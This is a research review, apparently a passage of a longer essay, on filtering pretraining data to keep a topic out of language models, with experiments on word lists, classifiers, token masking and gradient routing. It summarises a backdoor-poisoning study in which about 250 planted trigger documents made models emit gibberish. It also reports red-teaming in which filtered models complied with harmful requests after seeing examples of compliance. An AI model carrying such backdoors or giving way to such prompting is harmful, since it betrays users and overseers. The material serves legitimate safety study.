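These percentages need to be read with care for two reasons. The Olmo team had already run its own filter, so the pairs had survived a similar search, and the methods would look better on an untouched corpus. The definition of "same content" was also broad enough to include training examples that posed a more general problem than the test item, which few people would call paraphrases. The broad definition may still suit the firm, since a general casino program also teaches roulette.

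Developers know about this weakness. *K2-Horizon* (2026), on a family of open-source models, describes a search for runs of eight across 208 benchmarks and states that a paraphrased or translated item "will not be found". Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) goes further, describing a two-step process for the later training stages in which similarity measures select candidates and a language model judges each one. The process removed 20,671 training samples, about 0.09% of the total, which matched 6% of the questions in 30 benchmarks. Such methods need examples of what to look for, but the firm filtering its code model's data has only a subject to exclude.

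The parallel with a word list is inexact, because a word list is in one way more robust to rewording. A match on ten tokens fails when any one of them changes, whereas a word list needs only one listed word to remain. A paraphrase that reorders every sentence about roulette probably still contains the word "roulette". The parallel is closest for code whose programmer chose neutral names, because neither method has anything to match.

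### How much leftover material matters

A coverage gap defeats the firm's argument only if the model learns something from the files the filter missed. In the earlier example, a filter with 90% recall missed 1,000 of 10,000 gambling files. These would make up about 0.01% of the remaining files, which sounds negligible.

Spiesberger and colleagues tested the effect of a small amount of leftover material. They fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples. In one version of the data, 500 of the examples were reworded puzzles from half of a reasoning benchmark, four for each of 125 puzzles. Models trained on this version scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on the other half, which they had not trained on in any form, than models trained on clean data. The training therefore also helped with new puzzles of the same kind. For one of the three models, part of the difference arose because the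 model trained on clean data got worse.

In a separate experiment, the team trained on examples that resembled the puzzles but had different content, and scores barely moved. This is good news for the firm because it suggests that a model learns less from code that is merely related to gambling than from code that implements gambling under another name. But four copies per puzzle made up 5% of the training data, about 500 times the share of the firm's missed files. The models also trained on the data ten times in a short final stage, while the firm's files would be scattered through a long pretraining run.

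A case from pretraining itself is closer to the firm's. In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on about 40 gigabytes of web text after deliberately removing non-English pages. The model still learned some French. Rathi and Radford, who was the lead author of the GPT-2 paper, attribute this to short fragments inside English documents, such as a quoted French saying. The original paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, reports that a language detector found about 10 megabytes of French in the data, or 0.025% of the total.

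With a few example translations in the prompt, GPT-2 scored 5 BLEU when translating from English into French and 11.5 from French into English. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The best system of the time that had learned without translated text scored 33.5 from French into English. GPT-2 was thus a poor translator, particularly into French, which could have satisfied a developer who only wanted to keep it from being a useful one. But it still knew some French, so a developer who had promised customers that it knew none would have broken that promise.

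The leftover French was also unusually easy to learn from. English texts that quote a foreign phrase often explain it, so the fragments often came with something like a translation, and French shares many words with English. A thousand gambling programs with neutral names come with no such explanation, and their share of the training data is smaller. French's share of GPT-2's data was about two and a half times as large, though a roulette game is also much simpler than a language.

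In a 2024 part of their series *Physics of Language Models*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented biographies and measured how much the models could store. The models retained about 2 bits of information per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times, and about half as much when each appeared 100 times. These figures describe how efficiently a model filled to capacity stores facts, and they don't give the minimum number of appearances needed to learn one. They still suggest that a fact that survives filtering in only a few files is likely to be learned weakly.

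A 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute seems to suggest the opposite. The researchers planted documents in pretraining data to give models a backdoor, meaning a hidden reaction to a trigger. Each document contained a rare phrase followed by gibberish, so that the model would learn to write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. A hundred documents did not work reliably, but about 250 worked for every model tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

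The two results differ mainly because the models had to learn different things. The trigger phrase appeared nowhere else in the data, so no other document trained the model to continue it differently, and adding more clean text did not weaken the effect. All 250 documents also trained the same simple response. A fact about a person or a game competes with many similar facts for the model's limited capacity. The model must also retrieve that fact from questions worded in new ways, which is harder than reacting to a fixed phrase.

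The firm's missed files fall between these cases. By the standard of the backdoor study, 1,000 files are a lot, and their tiny share of the corpus is no reassurance. But they have no rare phrase in common, and the neutral names that got them past the filter also appear in millions of files about other things. If most of the 1,000 are copies of one roulette game, the model sees the same code repeatedly and may learn that game well. If they are 1,000 different programs, each with its own names and structure, the model learns less about any single game but gets more varied practice in what the programs share, such as drawing a result and settling a balance.

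## Methods that do not depend on a word list

The firm's filter misses the `settle` function because it looks only for particular strings, and the function contains none of them. Researchers have developed classifiers that instead score whole files or single tokens by how closely they relate to the topic. Other methods keep the restricted material in the training data but control which part of the model learns from it.

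### Classifier filters

To build a classifier filter, a developer first collects example files that people or a strong language model have labelled as restricted or unrestricted. A smaller language model turns each file into a list of numbers, h, that represents its content. The developer then fits a list of weights w and a constant b so that the score

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

is close to 1 for restricted examples and close to 0 for the others. The classifier then scores every file in the corpus, and the developer removes those that score above a threshold.

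Rathi and Radford built a classifier of this kind to find medical documents. They used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to label 128,000 academic papers and web pages, then fitted the classifier's weights on top of a 224-million-parameter model. On web pages it had not trained on, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.94, where 1 means no errors.

The threshold trades recall against precision, as it does for a word list. But a classifier gives every file a score, even one with no listed words, so lowering the threshold can eventually catch any restricted file. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that EleutherAI's classifier for hazardous biology had only 44% precision at 98% recall. To match those figures, the gambling firm could wrongly flag at most about 12,500 of its 10 million files, or one unrelated file in 800.

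A classifier catches more paraphrases than a word list because h depends on how words are used together. Files about the same subject tend to have similar values of h even if they share few words. A blackjack program that mentions a "croupier" and a "wager" can therefore score high, although neither word is on the firm's list. Context also helps with precision. Rathi and Radford give the example of "virus", which may concern medicine or computer security depending on the surrounding text.

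The `settle` function is harder to catch. A classifier learns whatever separates the two groups of examples, so if the firm finds its gambling examples by searching for "casino" and "roulette", the classifier can learn to rely on those words. The firm could discourage this by renaming the variables in some of its examples, but `settle` would still look much like accounting code. A large language model might recognise roulette from the numbers 37 and 35, but running one over billions of files is expensive, so developers generally use small classifiers.

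A classifier filter catches some of the synonyms, abbreviations and foreign words that a word list misses, provided that the labelled examples include them. It requires labelling those examples and running a small model once over the corpus. Rathi and Radford tested their classifier on prose, so it may be less accurate on source files.

### Filtering single tokens

Deleting whole documents is imprecise when only a passage in each is restricted, like the French sayings in GPT-2's English data. Rathi and Radford found that this was common for medicine. Only about 23% of the documents in their corpus contained no medical tokens. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. It therefore discarded about as much non-medical text as medical text, and left medical passages in many of the documents it kept.

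Their alternative was to label each token separately. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a language model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of content. About 600 of these features concerned medicine. A token counted as medical if at least two of them activated on it at four or more standard deviations above their average. The researchers then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one medical feature, so that it would cover all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.

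The model behind these features has 9 billion parameters, so running it over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute. Rathi and Radford instead used it to label a sample, then trained a much smaller token classifier on those labels. The classifier combines a model that processes text from left to right with one that processes it from right to left, so each token's score reflects the text on both sides. Its F1 score on web pages was 0.89.

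Researchers tried two ways of filtering flagged tokens. Loss masking drops their terms from the training loss, so the model never learns to predict them but still sees them when it predicts the tokens that follow. Token removal also replaces them with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

This difference could matter a great deal for code. Suppose a programmer has written "European roulette" in a comment above the `settle` function, and the classifier flags the comment but not the code. With loss masking, the comment stays in the model's input while the model learns to predict the function, so it can learn that code like this implements roulette. With token removal, the model learns the function without the comment. But removal leaves gaps in the text, which make the remaining tokens harder to interpret.

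Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, aiming to remove medicine and keep biology. They had to decide which topics counted as medicine, as the firm must decide how to classify its raffles. They included fields such as virology and neurology, but not psychiatry or public health.

They measured the effect as a compute slowdown. Suppose a filtered model trained with an amount of computing C_f reaches a certain loss on medical text, and a model trained on unfiltered data needs only C_b to reach the same loss. Then

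slowdown = C_f / C_b.

For the largest models, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. The researchers increased the training data in proportion to model size, so compute grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. This implies that the 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with token removal predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with about 20 million parameters, and the one trained with document filtering did about as well as an unfiltered model with about 330 million. The smallest model in the series had more than 20 million parameters, so the 7,000-fold figure was probably extrapolated beyond the measured points and is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

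Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a moderate difference in loss can correspond to a huge difference in compute, and a 7,000-fold slowdown does not mean that the model is 7,000 times worse at medicine. Comparing models by loss also favours methods that act on it directly, such as masking, so Rathi and Radford tested the largest models on questions as well. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. Their results in other sciences and the humanities did not noticeably change, though token filtering slightly reduced their scores in biology.

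The difference between the methods was clearer in open-ended answers. Token filtering cut the rate of correct answers to common health questions by a factor of 10 according to one part of the paper, and up to 20 according to another. Document filtering had a milder effect. One model trained with loss masking attributed botulism, a form of food poisoning, to bullying and social media. In a separate test on models with 521 million parameters, the researchers varied the threshold so that the filters removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When both methods reduced performance on medicine by the same amount, token filtering consistently reduced performance on biology less.

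The effect of filtering also lasted longer under further training than that of RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal representations of a subject. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered model. This took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, 3 times as many after loss masking, and 1.5 times as many after document filtering. But filtering had to start early to work well. Loss masking was about ten times less effective when it began only after 40% of training.

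For the gambling firm, token filtering would help with restricted passages inside unrestricted files, such as a betting routine in a long program. It needs finer labels than document filtering and a classifier that scores every token, although the scoring takes only a small fraction of the compute used for pretraining. It cannot find code in which no token looks restricted. Rathi and Radford also point out that their classifier detects medical knowledge, while the developer wants to remove whatever improves medical ability, and some of the tokens that improve it may not look medical. This may be a larger problem for code, where much of the relevant skill comes from general routines, but their experiments did not include a code model.

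### How labelling errors weaken the filter

Even the best token classifier disagreed with the original labels on about 11% of tokens. To measure the effect of such errors, Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels and trained new models on the resulting data. A small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective, and further increases had progressively smaller effects. Most of the benefit therefore depends on the last few percentage points of accuracy, which are usually the hardest to gain.

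A developer can partly compensate for a poor classifier by lowering the threshold for removing text. This removes nearly all of the restricted text, but also much of the unrestricted text. A large enough model can still learn the permitted subjects from what is left, because larger models need fewer examples. In the experiments, the balance between losing restricted abilities and keeping permitted ones improved with model size under aggressive filtering, but this filtering also made the models worse at everything.

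Giving every token the label of its sentence or document made the token classifiers only slightly worse. Token classifiers could also improve on labels from a much weaker classifier, whereas document classifiers trained on such labels did not. A firm without perfect examples of gambling code might therefore still train a useful token classifier.

However, the errors in the flipping experiment were random, so the filter still caught some examples of every kind of medical text. A classifier for gambling code would probably make most of its errors on gambling programs with neutral names, and might miss nearly all of those programs. An average error rate does not reveal this, because a classifier can catch 95% of gambling files while missing every file of one kind.

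### Steering material into parameters that can be deleted

The whole model learns from any data the filter misses, as it does from ordinary data. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) proposed reducing this leakage by choosing where in the model learning takes place.

In ordinary training, the software calculates a gradient for each example x. This tells it how a small change to each parameter θₖ would affect the loss L. It then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient routing multiplies this change by a mask, mₖ(x), which depends on both the parameter and the example. In its simplest form, the update is

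θₖ ← θₖ − η · mₖ(x) · ∂L(x)/∂θₖ,

where η sets the size of the step. A mask of 1 allows the usual change and a mask of 0 prevents it. Deleting an example from the data amounts to setting the mask to 0 for every parameter. Gradient routing sets it to 0 for most parameters and leaves it at 1 for a few, which the developer later deletes.

Cloud and colleagues carried this out in three steps they called Expand, Route, Ablate. They added neurons to some of the model's layers. During training, they used masks to concentrate the learning from restricted text in those neurons. They then deleted the added neurons and trained the model briefly on permitted text to repair the damage.

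The main test of gradient routing used a model with 28 million parameters that learned to write children's stories. The restricted stories, which made up 20% of the data, were those containing "forest", "tree" or "woodland", or one of their plurals. The researchers hid some of the labels and treated the unlabelled restricted stories as permitted ones. With complete labels, filtering removed the ability to write restricted stories more robustly than gradient routing did. Whenever some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of that ability, even after further training on 64 restricted stories. Gradient routing also made the model worse on permitted stories, and this effect grew with the amount of data the researchers routed.

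They attribute the advantage to an effect they call absorption. The extra neurons learn from the labelled examples to make predictions that are useful for the restricted topic. When the network processes an unlabelled example, those neurons are active and already predict part of it, so the rest of the network has less left to learn. Much of the new learning also goes into the same neurons. A comparison with an alternative design supports this explanation. In that design, unlabelled stories used only the ordinary part of the network, and the method failed whenever labels were missing.

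A short word list can also serve as a starting point for routing. Cloud and colleagues routed the single token "California" into one position in a model's internal representation. This position also became associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had routed no other tokens. In a larger, 700-million-parameter model, they routed 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine". They then deleted the affected neurons, repaired the model with ordinary text and trained it on two virology examples. Its loss was still 0.182 higher than before on hazardous biology text, compared with 0.032 on ordinary web text. The first figure fell only to 0.171 when they excluded the 20 tokens from the calculation, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words.

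This is encouraging for the gambling firm, which could use its four words to label the obvious examples and have the model learn related material in the same neurons. But "Oregon" appears in the same kinds of sentences as "California", while the `settle` function may have little in common with labelled gambling code. If the model processes the function as ordinary arithmetic, it will learn it in its ordinary parameters. None of these language-model tests used source code.

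### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues refined the method and called their version selective gradient masking. They reserve a small part of each layer for the restricted topic from the start, and treat the data in one of three ways depending on its label.

| Label | Reserved parameters | All other parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Used and updated | Used but not updated |
| Permitted | Switched off | Used and updated |
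| Unlabelled | Used and updated | Used and updated |

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero. These parameters are also switched off for permitted text during training, so the model learns to work without them. The masks apply directly to the parameters' updates, as in the formula above. Cloud and colleagues had instead blocked gradients at points inside the network, which disturbed other updates and did not stop all of the restricted learning.

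Shilov and colleagues measured leakage in a model of 64 million parameters trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the restricted material. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. After the deletion, the model performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. Leakage is the ratio of these two token counts, 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.7%. A filter's leakage is always 100% by this definition, because the model learns from everything the filter misses. Leakage stayed below 2% even with 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled, and was lower in larger models, though the models tested had only 8 to 64 million parameters.

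This test may be unusually favourable because Spanish is easy to tell apart from English. A second test targeted knowledge of biology in a model with 254 million parameters trained on the English Wikipedia. An existing classifier assigned each article a single topic, so biology inside an article on medicine or chemistry was not labelled as biology. These errors were systematic, like those the firm would face. The researchers compared selective gradient masking with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science. Masking left the model with less knowledge of biology than either filter did, and with more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did.

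The model needed 5% to 6% more compute to reach the same level on general text. Under fine-tuning, it took 350 steps to match an unfiltered model on biology, as did the strictly filtered model. The weakly filtered model took 325 steps, and a model treated with RMU took only 50. Shilov and colleagues measured all of this by loss, since models of this size are too weak for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities. Biology also made up almost 4% of the training tokens, probably more than a typical restricted topic would.

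The Wikipedia result suggests that routing can handle some systematic gaps in the labels. But biology in a medical article still uses the vocabulary of biology, which helps the model recognise it. A program with neutral names provides much weaker clues. The tests used stories and encyclopedia articles, so they do not show how well the method would work on such programs.

### GRAM and its test on specialised code

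Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended routing to several topics at once. Most of them work at AE Studio, a technology company that collaborated with Anthropic on the research. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), gives each restricted topic its own removable module in every layer. With h as the input to a layer's main block of neurons, the combined output is

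output = core(h) + m₁ · module₁(h) + m₂ · module₂(h) + …,

where each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. In their main test on real data, training went as follows:

1. On ordinary text, the model used and updated its core. For a fifth of these batches, it also used and updated one module chosen at random, so that its general performance would not depend on which modules were on.
2. On restricted text, it used the core and the module for that topic. Training always updated the module, but updated the core only half of the time.
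3. After training, the researchers switched off the modules for the topics they wanted to remove.

Letting the core learn from some restricted text improves general performance but makes the removal less effective. In a smaller experiment on children's stories, the researchers varied how often this happened, from never to always. General performance rose from 0.90 to 0.97, and performance on the removed topics rose from 0.69 to 0.89.

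These figures are compute ratios. A ratio of 0.69 means that the model did as well as an unfiltered one that had completed 69% of its training. The ratio can be high even for a removed topic because much of the skill needed to predict a story about aliens, for example, is general language skill. In the main experiment on stories, GRAM had a ratio of 0.77 on removed topics and filtering had 0.78. After fine-tuning on those topics, the ratios rose to 0.86 and 0.87. A model treated with an unlearning method went from 0.84 to 0.98, which is almost full recovery.

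The test on real data used a model with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and code and about 40 million tokens for each of four restricted topics. The topics were virology, nuclear physics, cybersecurity and programs in Lisp, a relatively rare programming language. On average over the topics, switching off a module worked about as well as filtering. The researchers also compared the methods at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with virology as the topic to keep. Larger models fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size on the removed topics. Roland and colleagues acknowledge in their summary that the larger models were still better at those topics than the smaller ones in absolute terms.

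With complete labels, GRAM's main advantage over filtering is therefore that it needs fewer training runs. A developer who wants to sell different versions of a model must train a new one for each filter, whereas four GRAM modules give 16 combinations from a single run. The gambling firm could turn on the gambling module for licensed casinos and leave it off for everyone else. Before publishing the model's weights, the firm would have to delete the module, because switching it off leaves the knowledge in the file.

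GRAM's results with missing labels bear more directly on the coverage gap. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the data and trained models with 400 million parameters. Filtering treated the unlabelled half as ordinary text, while GRAM used and updated all of its modules on it. The compute ratio on restricted topics was 0.85 with filtering and 0.60 with GRAM, while general performance was slightly better with filtering, at 0.99 against 0.96. A simpler alternative, which trains a model on filtered data and then adds a small adapter for each topic, matched GRAM when labels were complete but did no better than filtering when half were missing.

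This is the only routing experiment described here that includes source code as a restricted topic, but it is an easy case. Lisp is a language rather than a subject, and its syntax and file names make it easy to identify. Someone removing gambling software would have to find it in every language, among programs that look much like it. The cybersecurity test was also less demanding than it sounds, because its data consisted of research papers on security, cryptography, networks and operating systems. It tested whether the model could predict academic prose about the field, not whether it could write an attack.

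GRAM is still a research method. Anthropic writes in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not applied GRAM to any production model and may never do so. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text and did not test them on carrying out tasks. They also do not know how fine-tuning and reinforcement learning would affect the separation between the modules. This matters for code models, which go through both.

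The missing labels in the GRAM test were also spread across the topics regardless of how recognisable each example was. Roland and colleagues list errors that depend on the data as an open question. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* studies a version of this question in reinforcement learning, where the developer's monitor has systematic blind spots.

That 2026 paper uses much larger models, with 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in fine-tuning. But it adds the removable parts after pretraining, so deleting them cannot remove anything the model learned during pretraining. For the gambling firm, the deciding test would be to leave every program with neutral names unlabeled, train the model with routing, and check whether it can still write a roulette game after the deletion.

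## Experiments in which exclusion removed knowledge

The gambling firm's second premise is that a model does not learn to produce restricted content unless it trains on examples of it. Researchers can test this by training two otherwise identical models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and measuring the difference. Such comparisons are expensive because researchers have to train every model from scratch. EleutherAI paid for its training runs under a computing contract worth $476,000, and each run took about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips. The resulting study, *Deep Ignorance*, is unusually well documented and used a word list for most of its filtering.

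### A list of 6,178 biology terms

EleutherAI wanted to keep its models from learning facts that could help someone make a biological weapon. It used the public test WMDP-Bio as a stand-in so that it could publish its methods. The test has 1,273 four-option multiple-choice questions on advanced biology that is harmless in itself but related to dangerous work. It comes with 24,453 scientific papers labelled as containing such knowledge and 66,360 on general biology.

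The word list came from the labelled papers. EleutherAI set some aside for testing and used Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta, to search the other 15,231 for scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. It then used Llama to assess each term separately for relevance to biological risk. To exclude terms too common in general biology, EleutherAI kept only those with at least 40% of their occurrences in the restricted papers. This left 6,178 terms, such as "firefly luciferase" and "histone deacetylase inhibitors". The filter flagged any document containing at least two of them.

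The list had a recall of 98% and a precision of 58% on labelled papers that EleutherAI had held back. When the test also included web pages, precision fell to 44% and recall stayed at 98%. (These last two figures are for the word list, although Shilov and colleagues attribute them to EleutherAI's classifier.) The list had already flagged every web page in the test, so the recall figure does not account for restricted web pages that the list missed. EleutherAI did not measure precision or recall on the training corpus itself, because labelling enough of it would have taken too much work.

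The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were web text, from a collection of about 410 million documents. The last 50 billion were a mid-training mix, half of it web pages and the rest mostly academic text and examples of questions and instructions. EleutherAI compared an unfiltered model mainly with two filtered ones:

- The "strong" filter deleted every flagged document. This removed 8.42% of the documents in pretraining and 9.36% in mid-training.
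- The "weak" filter did the same in pretraining, but in mid-training it passed flagged documents to a classifier, which cleared about half of them. It removed 4.96% of the mid-training documents.

Even the "weak" version therefore filtered ten-elevenths of the training data with a plain word list. The filtered models repeated a little of their smaller corpora so that all the models trained on the same number of tokens. Building and running the most compute-intensive version of the filter, which used the classifier in both stages, took less than 1% of the compute used to train a model.

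### What the filtered models did not know

A model can score well above chance on WMDP-Bio without knowing much biology. Always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. EleutherAI also showed three other language models the answer choices without the questions, and each picked the right one at least half the time.

It therefore made two corrected versions of the test. The first leaves out the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly, so 868 remain. The second is a completion version, in which the model is never shown the options together. Software calculates the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers as a continuation of the question, adjusts for length, and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice. This version has 1,076 questions because it leaves out those that make no sense without a list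 of options.

| Filter | Corrected multiple choice | Completion | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Strong: word list in both stages | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak: word list, then word list and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list and classifier in both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

On the completion questions, the model trained with the strong filter did no better than guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, all of the filtered models scored 9 to 10 points above guessing. This margin may reflect general biology knowledge, which helps a model reject implausible options, as well as restricted knowledge from documents that the filter missed, but the scores alone can't separate the two.

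EleutherAI checked one other explanation, that the filters had removed so many quizzes that the models no longer understood the multiple-choice format. It trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on almost 99,000 multiple-choice exercises that it had screened with the word list. Both models improved by about 2 points on the corrected test, so the gap between them remained.

The general tests were MMLU, which covers 57 school and university subjects, and three tests of common sense and reading. The strong filter lowered the model's MMLU score by 1.7 points, while the weak filter hardly lowered it. The weak filter's higher average is almost entirely due to a 7-point rise on one reading test. That rise is more likely chance variation between training runs than a benefit of deleting biology papers.

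The filtered models also continued to perform worse than the unfiltered one after much further training on the removed papers, though they could use such material when it was in the prompt.

To go beyond exclusion, EleutherAI had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the restricted papers with false information and added the results to mid-training. The researchers expected this to make the trained model more confused about the subject, but its scores on the restricted questions often rose. They suspect that the biology-like text helped the model exploit shortcuts in the tests. If so, a model's score can rise without the model learning any correct facts, and small score differences between filtered models mean little.

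The unfiltered model was also fairly weak. EleutherAI trained it only until it passed 50% on the full test. It scored 53%, while Meta's similarly sized Llama 3.1 scored 72%. There would have been more knowledge for the filter to keep out of a stronger model, which might also have learned more from the documents the filter missed.

### Why a word list was enough

The list worked largely because biologists have their own technical vocabulary. "Histone deacetylase inhibitors" has one meaning, and programmers do not use it as a variable name. A research paper also uses many such terms, so the filter can miss most of them and still find two.

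Exclusion also worked better because the targets were facts. An explanation of what an enzyme does has to identify the enzyme, usually by name, whereas the `settle` function pays out on a roulette bet without naming the game. A document stripped of all its technical terms would pass the filter, but a model could learn few of the tested facts from it.

EleutherAI was also willing to delete more than it needed to. The strong filter removed about 34 million web documents, many of them harmless. Even the classifier removed some odd documents from the mid-training data, including a news report on oil prices and an encyclopedia article about a college basketball tournament, both of which mentioned the COVID-19 pandemic. Most of the deletions from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were probably mistakes too. Because the filtering hardly harmed the models, EleutherAI came to think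 that "underfiltering is a more common concern than overfiltering".

This may not hold for a code model. Most of the harmless documents that EleutherAI's filter removed were about medicine, biology or the pandemic, which make up a small part of the general tests. A gambling filter broad enough to catch `settle` would also delete code for random draws and account balances, which the firm's customers need for other purposes.

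Finally, the list suited the test unusually well, because the labelled papers included the ones from which WMDP's creators had written the questions. EleutherAI was therefore searching for the vocabulary of the test's own sources. WMDP's creators say its tests and datasets, which also cover other subjects, cost more than $200,000 to make. A developer starting with only the name of a topic would first have to collect and label examples, and could easily overlook part of the subject.

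### Anthropic's classifier and the "33%"

Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month, August 2025, but used a classifier and reported a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch, drawing the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models in a pair had the same number of examples.

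The team compared six ways of finding harmful documents and tested most of them on documents that a language model had written for the purpose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions, was the most accurate, with an F1 score of 0.96. Running it over a whole corpus would have cost too much, so the team chose a much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, which scored 0.94.

They also tried combining the two. Models trained on data filtered this way did slightly better on the harmful questions than models trained on unfiltered data, although Sonnet had come first in the accuracy test. Chen and colleagues suspect that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones. Based on the accuracy test alone, a developer would have expected the combination to work well. The problem appeared only when models trained with and without filtering were compared. They also tried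 adding a list of names associated with such weapons, but this brought no consistent improvement, perhaps because the fine-tuned classifier already caught most of the documents containing those names.

With the chosen classifier, accuracy on harmful questions from WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The team describes this as a 33% reduction, which can seem puzzling because the difference is only 2.9 percentage points. They counted only the part of each score above 25%, the result of guessing:

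share remaining = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67.

The filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Comparing scores with guessing is sensible because a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of the answers right.

The figure is easier to picture if one assumes that the model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random. Its accuracy is then

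a = k + (1 − k) / 4.

Solving for k, the share of answers the model had learned, gives 11.6% without the filter and 7.7% with it. These figures are rough because real models also make informed guesses, but they show that the model had learned few of the answers even without the filter.

The small starting margin also makes the percentage uncertain. Chen and colleagues give each score a margin of error of ±0.4 points, so the reduction could be as small as 25% or as large as 41%. They chose this threshold after trying several, which may make the result look better than it would in a fresh test.

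The same formula, applied to EleutherAI's scores, gives a reduction of 42% for the strong filter and 50% for the weak one on the corrected multiple-choice questions. On the completion questions, the reductions are 100% and 84%. The format of a test can therefore determine whether a filter seems to remove about half of a model's knowledge or nearly all of it. The two experiments used different questions and models, so comparing them does not show that a word list is better than a classifier.

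Anthropic's filter caused no significant drop in the model's performance on code, prose, MMLU, or questions about ordinary chemistry and biology. Results in mathematics were noisier, and filtering helped at some thresholds and hurt at others. For code, the team measured how well the model predicted existing programs. The result is reassuring for a developer who wants to remove weapons chemistry from a code model's general training text, but it is not evidence that the developer could do the same with a kind of program.

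### Larger models and better labels

In both experiments, some restricted documents probably got past the filter, so it is hard to tell what a model would learn from perfectly filtered data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) came closer to perfect filtering in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Protein language models learn to fill in missing parts of proteins, much as other language models learn to predict words. The restricted material was viral proteins, which the researchers could identify from the species labels in a public database. Their strictest filter also removed other proteins that closely resembled viral ones.

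The models had 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering made them worse at predicting viral proteins, and the gap grew with model size. At 650 million parameters, filtering raised the loss on viral proteins by about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) and changed the loss on other proteins by less than 0.01 nats.

Roland and colleagues had found the same pattern in text, for models of up to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that a small model mostly learns general features of language, which it can pick up from any text. A larger model has room for the details of each subject, but it cannot learn them from text on other subjects if the subject itself has been filtered out. The trend is encouraging for exclusion because commercial models are larger than any of those tested, but neither team has shown that it continues at that size.

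Filtered models still improved on viral proteins as they got larger, but by less than unfiltered models did. Maiwald and colleagues had their models predict how mutations would affect a protein, and compared the predictions with laboratory measurements. Between the smallest and largest unfiltered models, the average correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196. For models trained without viral proteins, it rose by 0.071, or 36% as much (margin of error 13% to 60%). This filter had left in the non-viral proteins that resemble viral ones, which may account for part of the improvement.

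The damage was also uneven. A single family of viruses accounted for about three-quarters of the largest model's loss of predictive ability. The unfiltered models had predicted this family best, so filtering could reduce performance most there. For some other families, filtering barely changed the predictions about mutations. An average over a whole topic can therefore hide parts on which exclusion had little effect. Restoring the lost ability through further training on the removed proteins cost only about $80, even for the largest model.

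Results from companies are harder to judge. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that OpenAI found filtering ineffective for its open-weight model gpt-oss. They think success may depend on how the filtering is done, but say developers often do not publish how much data they filtered or how much computing power they used to do it. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell whether the gpt-oss filter missed too much or the method itself failed.

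### Why behaviour is harder to exclude

Other studies from 2025 filtered out toxic and generally harmful text and got less encouraging results. *Safety Pretraining*, by Maini and colleagues, found that filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts than unfiltered ones, even after safety training. They suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it.

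EleutherAI examined two of Maini and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter models, one trained on unfiltered data and the other on data without toxic and harmful text. Their general abilities were about equal. EleutherAI then tried to make each model comply with 250 harmful requests. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to further training on harmful answers. When the prompt began with examples of compliance, the filtered model complied considerably more often than the unfiltered one.

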